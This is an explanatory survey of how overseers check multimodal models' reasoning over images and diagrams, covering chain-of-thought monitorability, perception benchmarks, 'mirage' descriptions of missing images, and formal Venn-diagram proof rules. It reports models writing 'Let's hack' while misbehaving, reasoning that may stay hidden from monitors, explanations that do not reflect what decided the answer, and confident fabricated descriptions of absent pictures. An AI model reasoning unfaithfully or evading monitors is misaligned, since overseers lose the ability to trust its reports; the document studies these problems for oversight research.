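# Checking the soundness of reasoning that multimodal models do over images and diagrams

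## What has to be checked when reasoning passes through a picture

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images as well as text. A user can give the model a photographed receipt, a geometry problem with its figure or a chart from a company report, and ask questions about what it shows. Some multimodal models can also edit images or generate new ones. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both run on multimodal models.

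Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. On a word problem, this text might contain an equation, a solution with a mistake in it, and a corrected solution. Developers train models to work this way because it lets them solve harder problems, but an overseer can also read the text to check what a model is doing. The overseer can be a person or a program, and is often a second model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement as one leading model reviewing both another model's actions and the reasoning text in which that model plans them.

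Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's chain of thought can be informative because of how the model is built. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text they produce. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has already written. The chain of thought therefore works as a memory, and a long enough series of steps, each needing the result of the last, has to pass through it. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and some have written things like "Let's hack" while misbehaving.

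This doesn't guarantee much. Korbak and colleagues concede that the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay inside the network while the written text looks harmless. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives reasons to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they improve, partly because stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

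An overseer checks a written argument by comparing each line with the lines before it. But when a line gives the height of a bar in a chart, the overseer has to compare it with the chart, which the model may have cropped, marked or redrawn while reasoning.

### How pictures get into the reasoning

A visual step is a reasoning step that reads, crops, marks, draws or generates a picture. How much an overseer can see depends heavily on which of these the model does.

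In the simplest case, the model encodes the picture once into a fixed set of numerical features, then reasons only in words. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) call this "thinking about images" in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*. The overseer can compare the model's sentences with the original picture but can't see the features. If the encoding lost a faint gridline, the overseer finds out only when the model writes something false, so the loss goes unnoticed if the model happens to guess right.

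Other models re-examine the image with a tool that crops, zooms or rotates it. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced this for o3 and o4-mini, two models since withdrawn from ChatGPT. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what a notebook says. The model zooms in, finds the writing upside down, crops the lower part of the page, turns it the right way up and reads out an entry for 4 February. The altered pictures appear among the steps. This is close to the best case for an overseer, because a crop only copies part of the original. It can omit something important but can't add anything, and the overseer can find the same region in the original and check whether it was the right place to look. The model can still misread a good crop, and OpenAI's announcement lists misreadings after correct tool calls among the known limitations.

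Drawing on the picture changes it more than cropping does. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a loop in which Google's model makes a plan, writes and runs Python code that alters the image, and takes the altered image as new input. Asked to count the fingers on a hand, it draws a box and a number over each finger it identifies. The overseer may get the code as well as the marked picture, which is more evidence than a crop supplies, but the marks also add content to the picture. If the model puts a sixth numbered box around a shadow, the next step, "there are six numbers", matches the marked picture. An overseer who compares each step only with the latest picture will miss the error, so they have to keep the original in view throughout. The same technique can produce a whole new diagram. Su and colleagues give the example of a model that writes code to draw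 a floor plan and then tries out furniture on it. They count the code as a record of the reasoning that others can verify.

A model that generates images can work without code. In the same furniture example, it would generate a realistic picture of the room with the new sofa in place and perhaps detect from it that the sofa blocks the way through. The overseer can see the finished picture but has no list of the operations that produced it. Because the model generates the whole picture afresh, it may also have changed things that should have stayed the same, such as the position of the door. Such pictures may also be hidden from the overseer. According to Google's developer guide *Nano Banana image generation*, the company's Gemini 3 image models generate up to two interim images before the final one, and the developer chooses whether the response includes them.

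Finally, there may be no picture to check. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) introduced a method in which the model places compact internal vectors, called latent visual tokens, in its chain of thought where a picture would have helped. The tokens stand in for intermediate pictures, and the model never turns them into images or words. Part of the attraction is speed, since generating full images is slow, as *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) notes. An overseer can read only the words before and after the vectors.

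The discussion so far assumes that the overseer sees everything the model displays, but people outside the company often don't. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activations, the raw chain of thought, a summarised or filtered version of it, and the explanation that an ordinary user reads. Each level further from the activations can lose information or add distortions. For example, a summary may drop hedges and self-corrections. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI's reasoning models returned only summaries, that Anthropic offered a mode that returned the raw text, and that Google's Vertex AI service showed the full reasoning in its console but gave outside programs only a cryptographic signature. Summaries can lose the evidence for a visual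 step entirely. If a summary mentions zooming in on the legend but doesn't include the crop, the overseer has nothing to compare it with.

### Four questions about one bar chart

Suppose a bar chart shows how many tents a shop sold in each of four months. The bars carry no numbers, so a reader has to judge their heights against the scale at the side. The true values are these:

| Month | Tents sold | Distance from 40 |
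|---|---|---|
| April | 30 | 10 below |
| May | 45 | 5 above |
| June | 35 | 5 below |
| July | 60 | 20 above |

A user asks whether the shop sold more than 40 tents a month on average. The model uses a drawing tool to add a red horizontal line to the chart at 40. It uses the line to sort the bars into those above 40 and those below, and reads their heights from the scale. May and July are above the line by 5 and 20, a total of 25. April and June are below it by 10 and 5, a total of 15. The surplus is bigger than the shortfall, so the average is above 40, and the model answers yes. This is correct, since the average is 42.5.

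An overseer has four things to ask about this solution.

- Is each statement about the picture grounded, meaning that it matches what the picture shows?
- Is the inference valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the statements it starts from are true?
- Does the picture made on the way show what the model asked for? This is rendering accuracy.
- Is the displayed reasoning faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually decided the answer?

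Any one of these can fail while the other three come out fine, and the answer can still be right every time.

A grounding error can leave the final answer correct. If the model reads July's bar as 65 instead of 60, the surplus becomes 30, which is still more than 15, so the answer is still yes. The arithmetic follows from the readings, the red line is in the right place, and the model did reach its answer this way. Grading only the final answer would miss the error. The answer is correct by luck, because if the model had read July as 45, the surplus would have been 10 and the same arithmetic would have produced a wrong answer.

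The model could also read all four bars correctly but reason badly. It might note that two of the four bars, including the tallest, rise above the line, and conclude that the average must be above 40. Both observations and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A shop that sold 10, 45, 10 and 50 tents would also have two bars above the line, including the tallest, but its average would be under 29. This kind of failure also happens without pictures. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers in grade-school mathematics often come with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems.

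For the third question, the model calls the tool to draw a line at 40, but the tool draws it at 38. The mistake is harmless here because May and July are above both heights and April and June are below both, so the model still sorts the bars correctly. It also reads them correctly off the scale and reaches a valid conclusion. If June's bar had been at 39, the misplaced line would have put it on the wrong side.

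This fault seems common enough to deserve its own question. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four multimodal models work through 1,200 problems while a separate program carried out their requests to highlight, crop or draw. Another model, GPT-5.4, then picked one key visual step from each solution and graded it 0, 0.5 or 1 on several measures. All four models averaged above 0.95 on whether the request was relevant to the problem, but they averaged about 0.6 on whether the resulting picture showed what they had requested. Two people who audited a sample of the grades found 70 percent of those on the second measure fully reasonable and 93 percent at least partly so. The 0.6 is therefore a rough figure, but the gap is too wide to be explained by noisy grading alone. The fault may not lie with the reasoning model, since a different program did the drawing. The question hardly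 arises when a model looks once and makes no picture, and for a crop the only question is whether the tool cut out the requested region.

The last failure can't be found by rereading the solution, because every step in it is correct. The readings are right, the argument is valid and the line is at 40, but the model based its answer on the chart's title, "A strong season for tents". It would have said yes whatever the bars showed. To detect this, the overseer has to run an intervention, a test that changes one part of the reasoning and observes whether the answer changes. For example, if the overseer replaces July's 60 with 45 in the written steps, a model that relies on those steps should switch to no.

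So the fourth question, faithfulness, needs a different kind of evidence from the others. With enough access, an overseer can settle the first three by comparing visible things: a sentence with a picture, a conclusion with its premises, and a request with its result. Checking faithfulness means comparing what is visible with a computation that the overseer mostly can't see.

### "Sound" and "faithful"

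Two words cause trouble in this literature because each has more than one meaning.

Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. By that standard, the first two faulty solutions are both unsound, because the one with July at 65 has a false premise and the one about the tallest bar contains an invalid inference. Logicians also call a system of rules sound when the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. For example, "If the total surplus over a line exceeds the total shortfall, the average is above the line" is a sound rule, but "If the tallest bar and one other rise above the line, so does the average" is not. A sound rule applied to a misread bar still gives an unsound argument, so a proof that a system of diagram rules is sound does not show that anyone has read a particular diagram correctly.

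"Faithful" is worse, because papers on multimodal models use it for both the first and the fourth question. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, separate the two. They call a step perceptually faithful when the image supports it, which is what "grounded" means above, and behaviourally faithful when it reflects the decision behind the answer. In one of their examples, a bicycle stands near a yellow bus. The model wrongly describes the bicycle as yellow, then gives an answer that fits the rest of its reasoning. They class that reasoning as behaviourally faithful but perceptually unfaithful. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, mean something closer to the behavioural sense. For them, the words and image crops in the reasoning should causally affect the answer and contain enough information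 to reach it. *See2Think* uses the word in a third sense, calling its score for rendering accuracy "render faithfulness".

A reported gain in faithfulness can therefore be hard to interpret. Li, Xu and colleagues improved perceptual faithfulness by up to 24 percent with a method that checks whether the objects named in each step are present in the image. They chose that target because an overseer can test it directly, whereas the other kind of faithfulness depends on inaccessible internal workings. They hypothesised that behavioural consistency tends to follow once the reasoning is grounded. That may be true, but it doesn't always follow. In the example of the tent chart with the persuasive title, every statement is grounded, but none of them decided the answer.

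## Did the model read the picture correctly?

The best current models read simple pictures correctly most of the time, but not reliably enough for an overseer to trust their readings without checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text only and some with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

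Small error rates add up when a chain of thought depends on many readings. Suppose a model gets each reading right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It would then get all four readings of the tent chart right 89 percent of the time, and all ten readings of a ten-bar chart right 74 percent.

Two other recent benchmarks also suggest that perception is the main weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in current models on 2,876 questions about pictures that ordinary people answer easily. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on image and video tasks. In 94 percent of them, the model had misread something in the scene or missed something that the scene implied, so faulty reasoning from correctly read facts explains 6 percent at most. I'd be cautious about relying heavily on that split, because another model, Claude Opus 5,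 assigned the causes from the question, the correct answer and the failing model's answer, and you can't always tell from a wrong answer whether a model misread the scene or reasoned badly.

When at least five models failed a task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. A model that checks another model may therefore misread the picture in the same way.

### Checking a chain sentence by sentence

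In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) use a second model, the judge, to check a model's reasoning against the picture. The judge receives the question, the picture and the chain of thought, and first writes a short description of the picture. It then labels each sentence in the chain as perception, if it describes something in the picture, or reasoning, if it draws a conclusion. Finally, it compares each perception sentence with the picture and labels it faithful if it is grounded in the picture, or unfaithful if it is not.

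In one example from Uppaal and colleagues, a question shows two solutions and asks which contains more dissolved particles. The model writes that it needs to compare the numbers, that solution A has five particles, that solution B has four, and that the answer is therefore A. The two sentences that give counts are perception sentences, and the annotator marks one of them as unfaithful to the image. The Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) is the fraction of perception sentences that are unfaithful, so it is 1/2 for this reasoning chain. Uppaal and colleagues compute the UPR over a whole dataset.

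To validate the judge, two members of the team labelled 300 chains. The chains averaged 5.7 sentences, a little over half of them perception, and each annotator found an average of 0.6 ungrounded sentences per chain. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 0.93 on the number of perception sentences and 0.69 on the number of ungrounded ones, though the second score fell to 0.56 on school science questions. Uppaal and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. But they compared only the counts per chain, so if a person flags the second sentence and the judge flags the third, the two agree perfectly. The 0.69 may therefore overstate how well the judge finds errors.

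The team also used a judge to repair chains. While the model reasons, a detector (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) looks for the first sentence that misdescribes something relevant to the question. The model is then given the picture and the chain so far, is told that the chain's last sentence is wrong, and has up to three tries to rewrite only that sentence. It then continues from the repaired chain, and the detector checks the new sentences.

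The tests covered four models with about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, on three sets of multiple-choice questions about perception. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Questions | UPR before repair | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
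| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 | 2.3 | 50.7 | 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 | 1.4 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 | 3.1 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

UPR fell in every case and accuracy rose in five of the six. The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge. For UPR, one Claude model chose the sentences to rewrite and another graded the result. Of the 5,532 sentences that the detector sent back for repair, 2,217 (40 percent) were still wrong after three tries.

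A model can have a low UPR and still give wrong answers. ThinkLite-VL had both its lowest UPR and its lowest accuracy on MMVP. Part of the reason may be that UPR counts every perception sentence equally. If a model writes ten correct sentences about a chart's colours and layout and one that misreads the bar for July, its UPR is only 9 percent, even if the answer depends on that bar.

Repair also makes it harder for an overseer to find out how the model first read the picture. The final chain contains a correct description, but the model produced it only after the detector had rejected an earlier one. The misreading is lost unless the overseer keeps both versions.

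### Errors that these checks miss

A judge that checks only what the model wrote can't find what it left out. To find omissions, the overseer needs to know what a complete description would contain. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, met this need by building 3,000 pairs of nearly identical pictures with known differences. In each pair, they edited a real photograph by recolouring, moving or removing an object, and people verified the edits. The researchers then asked 12 models to compare the two pictures.

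On image pairs with two to five differences, the models made few false claims about removed objects but missed most of the real removals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a removal, it was right 94 percent of the time, but it reported only 38 percent of the real removals. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the figures were 98 and 24 percent. An overseer who checked only the removals the models reported would have found almost no errors.

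Lv and colleagues also scored how well the written reasoning matched the real differences. The best model, GLM-4.5V, detected that there was a difference in 92.5 percent of pairs but scored only 58.3 percent on this measure, so noticing a change is evidently much easier than describing it.

Lv and colleagues also tested whether models contradict themselves. They asked each model, in separate questions, whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different, and counted how often it gave the same answer to both. GPT-4o's contradiction rate rose from 5 percent on easy pairs to 23 percent on hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's rose from 17 to 38 percent. Lv and colleagues conclude that models guess when they can't make out a detail, instead of expressing uncertainty. But several open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs. InternVL2.5-8B's rate fell from 33 percent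 on easy pairs to 13 percent on hard ones. This may be because a model that misses the difference entirely will consistently call the pictures the same. If so, consistent answers are weak evidence that a model has read the pictures correctly.

Li and colleagues separate perceptual from behavioural faithfulness and measure the first with a narrower check. A language model lists the objects mentioned in each reasoning step. One vision model then estimates the probability that each object is in the picture, and another tries to locate it. The combined score gives the first result a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3. Combined scores below 0.4 become 0, those above 0.6 become 1, and those in between stay the same. The chain's score is the average over the objects in each step, then over the steps.

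Ordinary reasoning chains from three models scored an average of 46 to 48 percent across four benchmarks. A procedure that rewrites low-scoring steps raised the averages to between 52 and 59 percent. Some gain was likely because the same score was used to choose which steps to rewrite and to measure the improvement.

More importantly, the check covers only whether objects are present. The sentence that wrongly calls a bicycle yellow would probably pass, because the picture contains a bicycle. Li and colleagues mention checks on attributes and relations as possible extensions. Charts need those checks, because a model can misread the height of July's bar without mentioning anything absent from the chart.

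In another example from Li and colleagues, a model answers a visual puzzle correctly but wrongly describes it as having alternating arrows and a growing number of dots. They think the model picked the answer by association and made up the explanation afterwards, but their object check can show only that a description doesn't fit the picture.

### How re-checking fades

A model could catch some of its own misreadings by looking at the picture again. To study how often models do this, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, cut each chain of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark visual and verbal reflection. In visual reflection, the model questions its reading of the picture, for example by writing that it should double-check the image. In verbal reflection, it questions its argument. Visual reflection declined steadily from the start of the chain, while verbal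 reflection rose until around the middle and then fell.

That pattern isn't necessarily a fault, since a person solving a geometry problem also studies the figure first and calculates later. In a second, more worrying experiment, Jin and colleagues covered crucial parts of the pictures with mosaics, so the right response was to decline to answer. The models expressed more doubt about both the picture and their reasoning, but often answered anyway. An overseer who reads "let me check the image again" therefore can't assume the check will change anything.

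Attention, the mechanism by which a model weights different parts of its input as it writes, showed a similar shift. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, it moved from the picture to the reasoning text as the chain grew. Lv and colleagues found that attention to the picture also declined in Qwen2.5-VL. They also found cases where a model attended to the right part of a picture but described it wrongly, which they interpret as the model reading the picture correctly and then overriding that reading. Attention maps can't establish that, because the model may instead have misread that part of the picture.

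Writing out more reasoning can hurt perception. In the general models Jin and colleagues tested, a chain of thought raised scores by 6.1 percent on mathematical problems but lowered them by 4.8 percent on counting objects and by 4.6 percent on locating them. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models that can crop and zoom may do better. In one example, o3 zoomed in on a mosaic, found the detail unreadable and declined to answer.

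### Descriptions of pictures that don't exist

Unlike in the experiments above, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models no picture in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories, and sent them with nothing attached. A good response would point out that the picture is missing, but the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described a picture more than 60 percent of the time on average.

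Models sometimes describe a picture they were never given, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model adds false details to a picture it has. With no picture, Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When the instructions told models to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluations often do, most of them produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The medical pictures they imagined tended to show disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to a false alarm.

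Mirages often produce correct answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six well-known benchmarks with and without the pictures, and report that the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy on average without them. Some of this is luck, since guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. The question counts they give for three of the benchmarks also imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy there. Even so, the models scored far above chance without the pictures.

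Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The radiologists hadn't trained on the benchmark's questions, so the comparison doesn't measure medical skill. But it shows that the questions contain enough clues for a model to score highly and write convincing explanations without an X-ray.

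Benchmark designers often look for such clues by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. This test seems to underestimate the problem. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it to guess than when they left the picture out without saying so. They suggest that a model which behaves as if it had a picture draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. Or the instruction to guess might make the model more cautious. In either case, a question can pass the guessing test and still be answerable without its picture.

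Their alternative, called B-Clean, runs every model without pictures and removes each question that any of them gets right. That removed about three quarters of the questions. In this table, which gives rounded percentages, the last column is accuracy with pictures on the questions that remained:

| Benchmark | Model | With pictures | Without pictures | With pictures, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
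| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76 | 48 | 67 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 50 | 68 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 45 | 73 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 66 | 44 | 41 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 49 | 39 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 78 | 38 | 52 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 62 | 44 | 15 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 45 | 22 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 32 | 23 |

The filter discards many questions that do need the picture, because if three models guess blindly among five options, at least one will be right on 49 percent of questions. The questions that remain are ones the models got wrong from the text alone. GPT-5.1 may have kept answering from the text even when shown the picture, which could explain why it scored 15 percent on the filtered microscopy questions, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare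 the models that took part in the filtering.

A model may use the picture it is given, but an overseer can't easily tell, because descriptions written with and without a picture look alike. A description is evidence of seeing only if the model would have written something different about a different picture. If a model writes "the lungs are clear" for healthy lungs, for diseased lungs and for no X-ray at all, the sentence carries no information about the patient, however fluent it is and even when it happens to be true. When the sentence is true, comparing it with the X-ray would confirm that the X-ray supports it, but to find out whether the model used the X-ray, an overseer has to intervene, for example by swapping or removing the image.

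### Why models answer without looking

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train models. Standard training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer. A model that uses both the question and the picture can do better than one that uses only the question, and the most it can gain is the information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. In symbols, with A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the picture, the gap in training loss between the best model that ignores pictures and the best model overall is

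I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question is "yes" 90 percent of the time, and the picture always settles it. Looking then saves 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. At 99 percent "yes" it saves only 0.08 bits. The more predictable the answers, the less training penalises a model for ignoring the picture.

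Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched pictures, so nothing teaches the model to decline. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it instead answers as if it had seen the picture that would most likely accompany such a question. People tend to take and keep pictures that show something noteworthy, which would explain why imagined scans so often show disease.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages inside two open models, this time with the pictures present. They labelled a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words when they removed the picture. This label is imperfect, since a model may use a picture that happens to confirm the answer it would have given anyway. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations. To stop the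 probes from relying on the topic, they compared responses to paraphrases of the same question about the same picture.

On these pairs, simple probes of the models' main internal pathway were right 57 to 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses generally did worse. Probes that compared activations with and without the picture reached 97 percent on one benchmark, but the label also came from comparing responses with and without the picture, so the high score is less surprising.

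Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. They base this mainly on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on a set of radiology questions whose wording didn't help one of the models find the correct answer, so text clues alone didn't seem to explain its mirages there. If they are right, removing text clues from training data and benchmarks would address only the first kind. They call the idea a hypothesis, and they haven't yet altered the activations to see whether the mirages stop.

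Ahmed and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They trained models on each question with its correct picture, a blank picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind, and taught them to decline in the last three cases. Before this training, the models produced mirages in 45 to 88 percent of the cases where they should have declined, and afterwards in 3 to 18 percent. But the training also made models sometimes refuse to answer when the picture was correct. For one model, the rate of these false refusals varied from 3.5 to 25 percent between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

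Training eliminated mirages on blank pictures. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. People also find these cases hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 cases with blank pictures.

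## When a logic diagram supports a conclusion

Even a model that reads a picture correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Logicians guard against this in written arguments with rules about which sentences may follow from which, so that a checker can accept or reject each step by its form alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001), people reasoned with diagrams in logic and mathematics for centuries, and logicians began to equate reasoning with sequences of sentences only in the 20th century. On that view, a diagram could help someone find a proof but couldn't be part of it. Since the 1990s, however, logicians have written rules for several kinds of diagram and proved them sound. Many of these diagrams use circles to represent sets.

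### From Euler's circles to Shin's rules

The mathematician Leonhard Euler used circles to represent classes in 1768. Circle A inside circle B means that all A are B, and separate circles mean that no A is B. If you draw C inside A and A inside B, C ends up inside B, so you can see that all C are B.

Statements with "some" were harder. Euler drew "some A is B" as two overlapping circles, but in that picture part of A also lies outside B, so a reader could just as well take it to mean that some A is not B. He also had trouble with this argument:

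- No A is B.
- Some C is A.
- Therefore, some C is not B.

The argument is valid because the Cs that are A can't be B. But the premises don't specify how B relates to the rest of C, and Euler's circles can't leave that unspecified. So Euler had to draw three diagrams, with B outside C, inside C and partly overlapping C, and claimed that a reader could see the conclusion in each.

John Venn objected in 1881 that Euler's circles show how classes are actually related, though we often have only "imperfect knowledge" of that. He started from a diagram in which the circles overlap in every possible way, which by itself gives no information about the classes, and shaded a region to mark it as empty. Shading the overlap of A and B means that no A is B, and shading the part of A outside B means that all A are B. Both statements can be true if there are no As, in which case all of A is shaded. Euler's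 circles can't show both statements together, because one circle would have to be both inside and outside the other.

Venn had no mark for "some". About twenty years later, the philosopher Charles Peirce put an x in a region to show that it isn't empty, replaced Venn's shading with an o, and joined marks with a line to mean "or". He was probably also the first to write rules for turning one diagram into another, though he couldn't prove that his rules were correct or that he had enough of them. His marks made the diagrams more expressive but much harder to read. For example, he needed eight marks in four linked pairs to state that either there are As and all of them are B, or there are Bs and none of them is A.

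Sun-Joo Shin turned this into a formal system in her dissertation, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation* (1991). Her first system, Venn-I, keeps Venn's shading and Peirce's x, and uses lines only to join x's. Her second, Venn-II, also lets a line between whole diagrams mean "or", so Peirce's eight marks become two simple diagrams joined by a line.

Each system has a syntax that determines what counts as a diagram and which changes are allowed, and a semantics that determines what a diagram means. The usual way to test an argument with Venn diagrams is to draw the premises and the conclusion separately, then check whether you can read the conclusion's diagram off the premises' diagram. As Shin (1995) explains in *Venn-I*, drawing a premise is like translating an English sentence into a formal language, which requires knowing the syntax and semantics of both.

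### One argument, rule by rule

A Venn-I diagram consists of a rectangle, which stands for everything under discussion, and closed curves, shading, X's and lines. An X-sequence is a single X or several X's joined by lines, and it means that at least one of the marked regions has something in it. Castro-Manzano (2017), in *Remarks on the Idea of Non-monotonic (Diagrammatic) Inference*, summarises Shin's six rules:

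- **Erasure:** remove a curve, some shading or a whole X-sequence.
- **Erasure of part of an X-sequence:** remove an X that lies in a shaded region and reconnect the rest.
- **Spreading:** extend an X-sequence with an X in another region.
- **Introduction:** draw a new rectangle or curve.
- **Conflicting information:** if a region has both shading and an X-sequence, move to any diagram at all.
- **Unification:** combine two diagrams into one that keeps the curves, shading and X's of both.

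The proof of Euler's difficult argument starts with two diagrams. One has curves A and B with their overlap shaded. The other has curves A and C with an X in their overlap.

| Step | Rule | Change | Meaning of the diagram afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unification | Combine the diagrams. B now divides the overlap of A and C in two, so put an X in each part and join them. | No A is B, and some C is A. |
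| 2 | Erasure of part of an X-sequence | Remove the X inside all three curves, because that region is shaded. | No A is B, and something is both C and A but not B. |
| 3 | Spreading | Add a linked X in the part of C outside both A and B. | No A is B, and some C is not B. |
| 4 | Erasure | Remove the shading. | Some C is not B. |
| 5 | Erasure | Remove curve A. The two X's are now in the same region and count as one. | Some C is not B. |

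After step 2, the diagram already shows the conclusion, so a person would usually stop there and read the answer. The later steps only discard information until the diagram matches the conclusion. But a checker can test every step by comparing the diagrams before and after it. It would reject a proof that removed curve A and spread the shading over the whole of B, because the resulting diagram would mean that there are no Bs.

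The rules also block invalid arguments. Suppose a model reasons that some C is A and some A is B, so some C is B. After unification, the overlap of A and C has two linked X's, one inside B and one outside. To reach the conclusion, the model would have to remove the X outside B. The rules allow that only if the X is in a shaded region, and this one isn't.

Shin proved that her rules are sound and complete. Let Δ be a set of premise diagrams and D another diagram. Write Δ ⊢ D if the rules lead from Δ to D, and Δ ⊨ D if D is true in every situation in which all the diagrams in Δ are true. The two results are then:

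- Soundness: if Δ ⊢ D, then Δ ⊨ D.
- Completeness: if Δ ⊨ D, then Δ ⊢ D.

Soundness means that an overseer who has checked each step can trust that the conclusion follows from the premises. Completeness means that if no series of steps leads to a conclusion, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Shin's completeness theorem covered finite sets of premises, and Hammer and Danner extended it to infinite sets in an eight-page proof. Miller's *A Brief Proof of the Full Completeness of Shin's Venn Diagram Proof* (2006) proves the extended theorem in five lines by translating each diagram into a sentence of first-order logic that is true in exactly the same situations. Models give only finitely many premises, so checking their reasoning doesn't require the extension, but the translation is still useful because it lets an overseer check a Venn diagram proof with ordinary tools for written logic.

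The theorems cover only what the diagrams can express. Venn-II is equivalent to monadic first-order logic, which can describe the properties of things but not relations between them. It can express "some bars are red" but not "every red bar is taller than some blue bar".

### Conclusions that come free with the drawing

Suppose nothing is in both set P and set Q, and everything in set R is in P. To draw this with Euler's circles, you put P and Q apart and R inside P. This also puts R apart from Q, which shows that nothing is in both of them. You never drew that fact deliberately, whereas someone with only the two sentences would have to infer it. Logicians call such a conclusion a free ride.

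Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima, in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, explain the difference by asking which parts of a representation carry meaning on their own. On a metro map, the line between Piccadilly Circus and Green Park means the two stations are directly connected, whatever the rest of the map shows. A map has many such parts, but a sentence often has only one, the sentence as a whole. In "P ∩ R ⊆ Q", which means everything in both P and R is in Q, you can't treat "R ⊆ Q" as a separate fact.

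Stapleton and colleagues define observing a fact as picking out one of these meaningful parts and restating what it means. A diagram has an observational advantage over some sentences when a reader can observe a fact in the diagram but would have to infer it from the sentences. They prove that Euler diagrams are "observationally complete", which roughly means that a reader can observe everything that follows about the sets in the diagram. They also prove that set-theory sentences are "observationally devoid", which roughly means that a reader can only restate them.

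Stapleton, Shimojima and Jamnik note in *The Observational Advantages of Euler Diagrams with Existential Import* that observational advantages are more general than free rides, which earlier writers thought arose only when someone translates sentences into a diagram. Observational advantages therefore also apply when a user gives a model a finished diagram.

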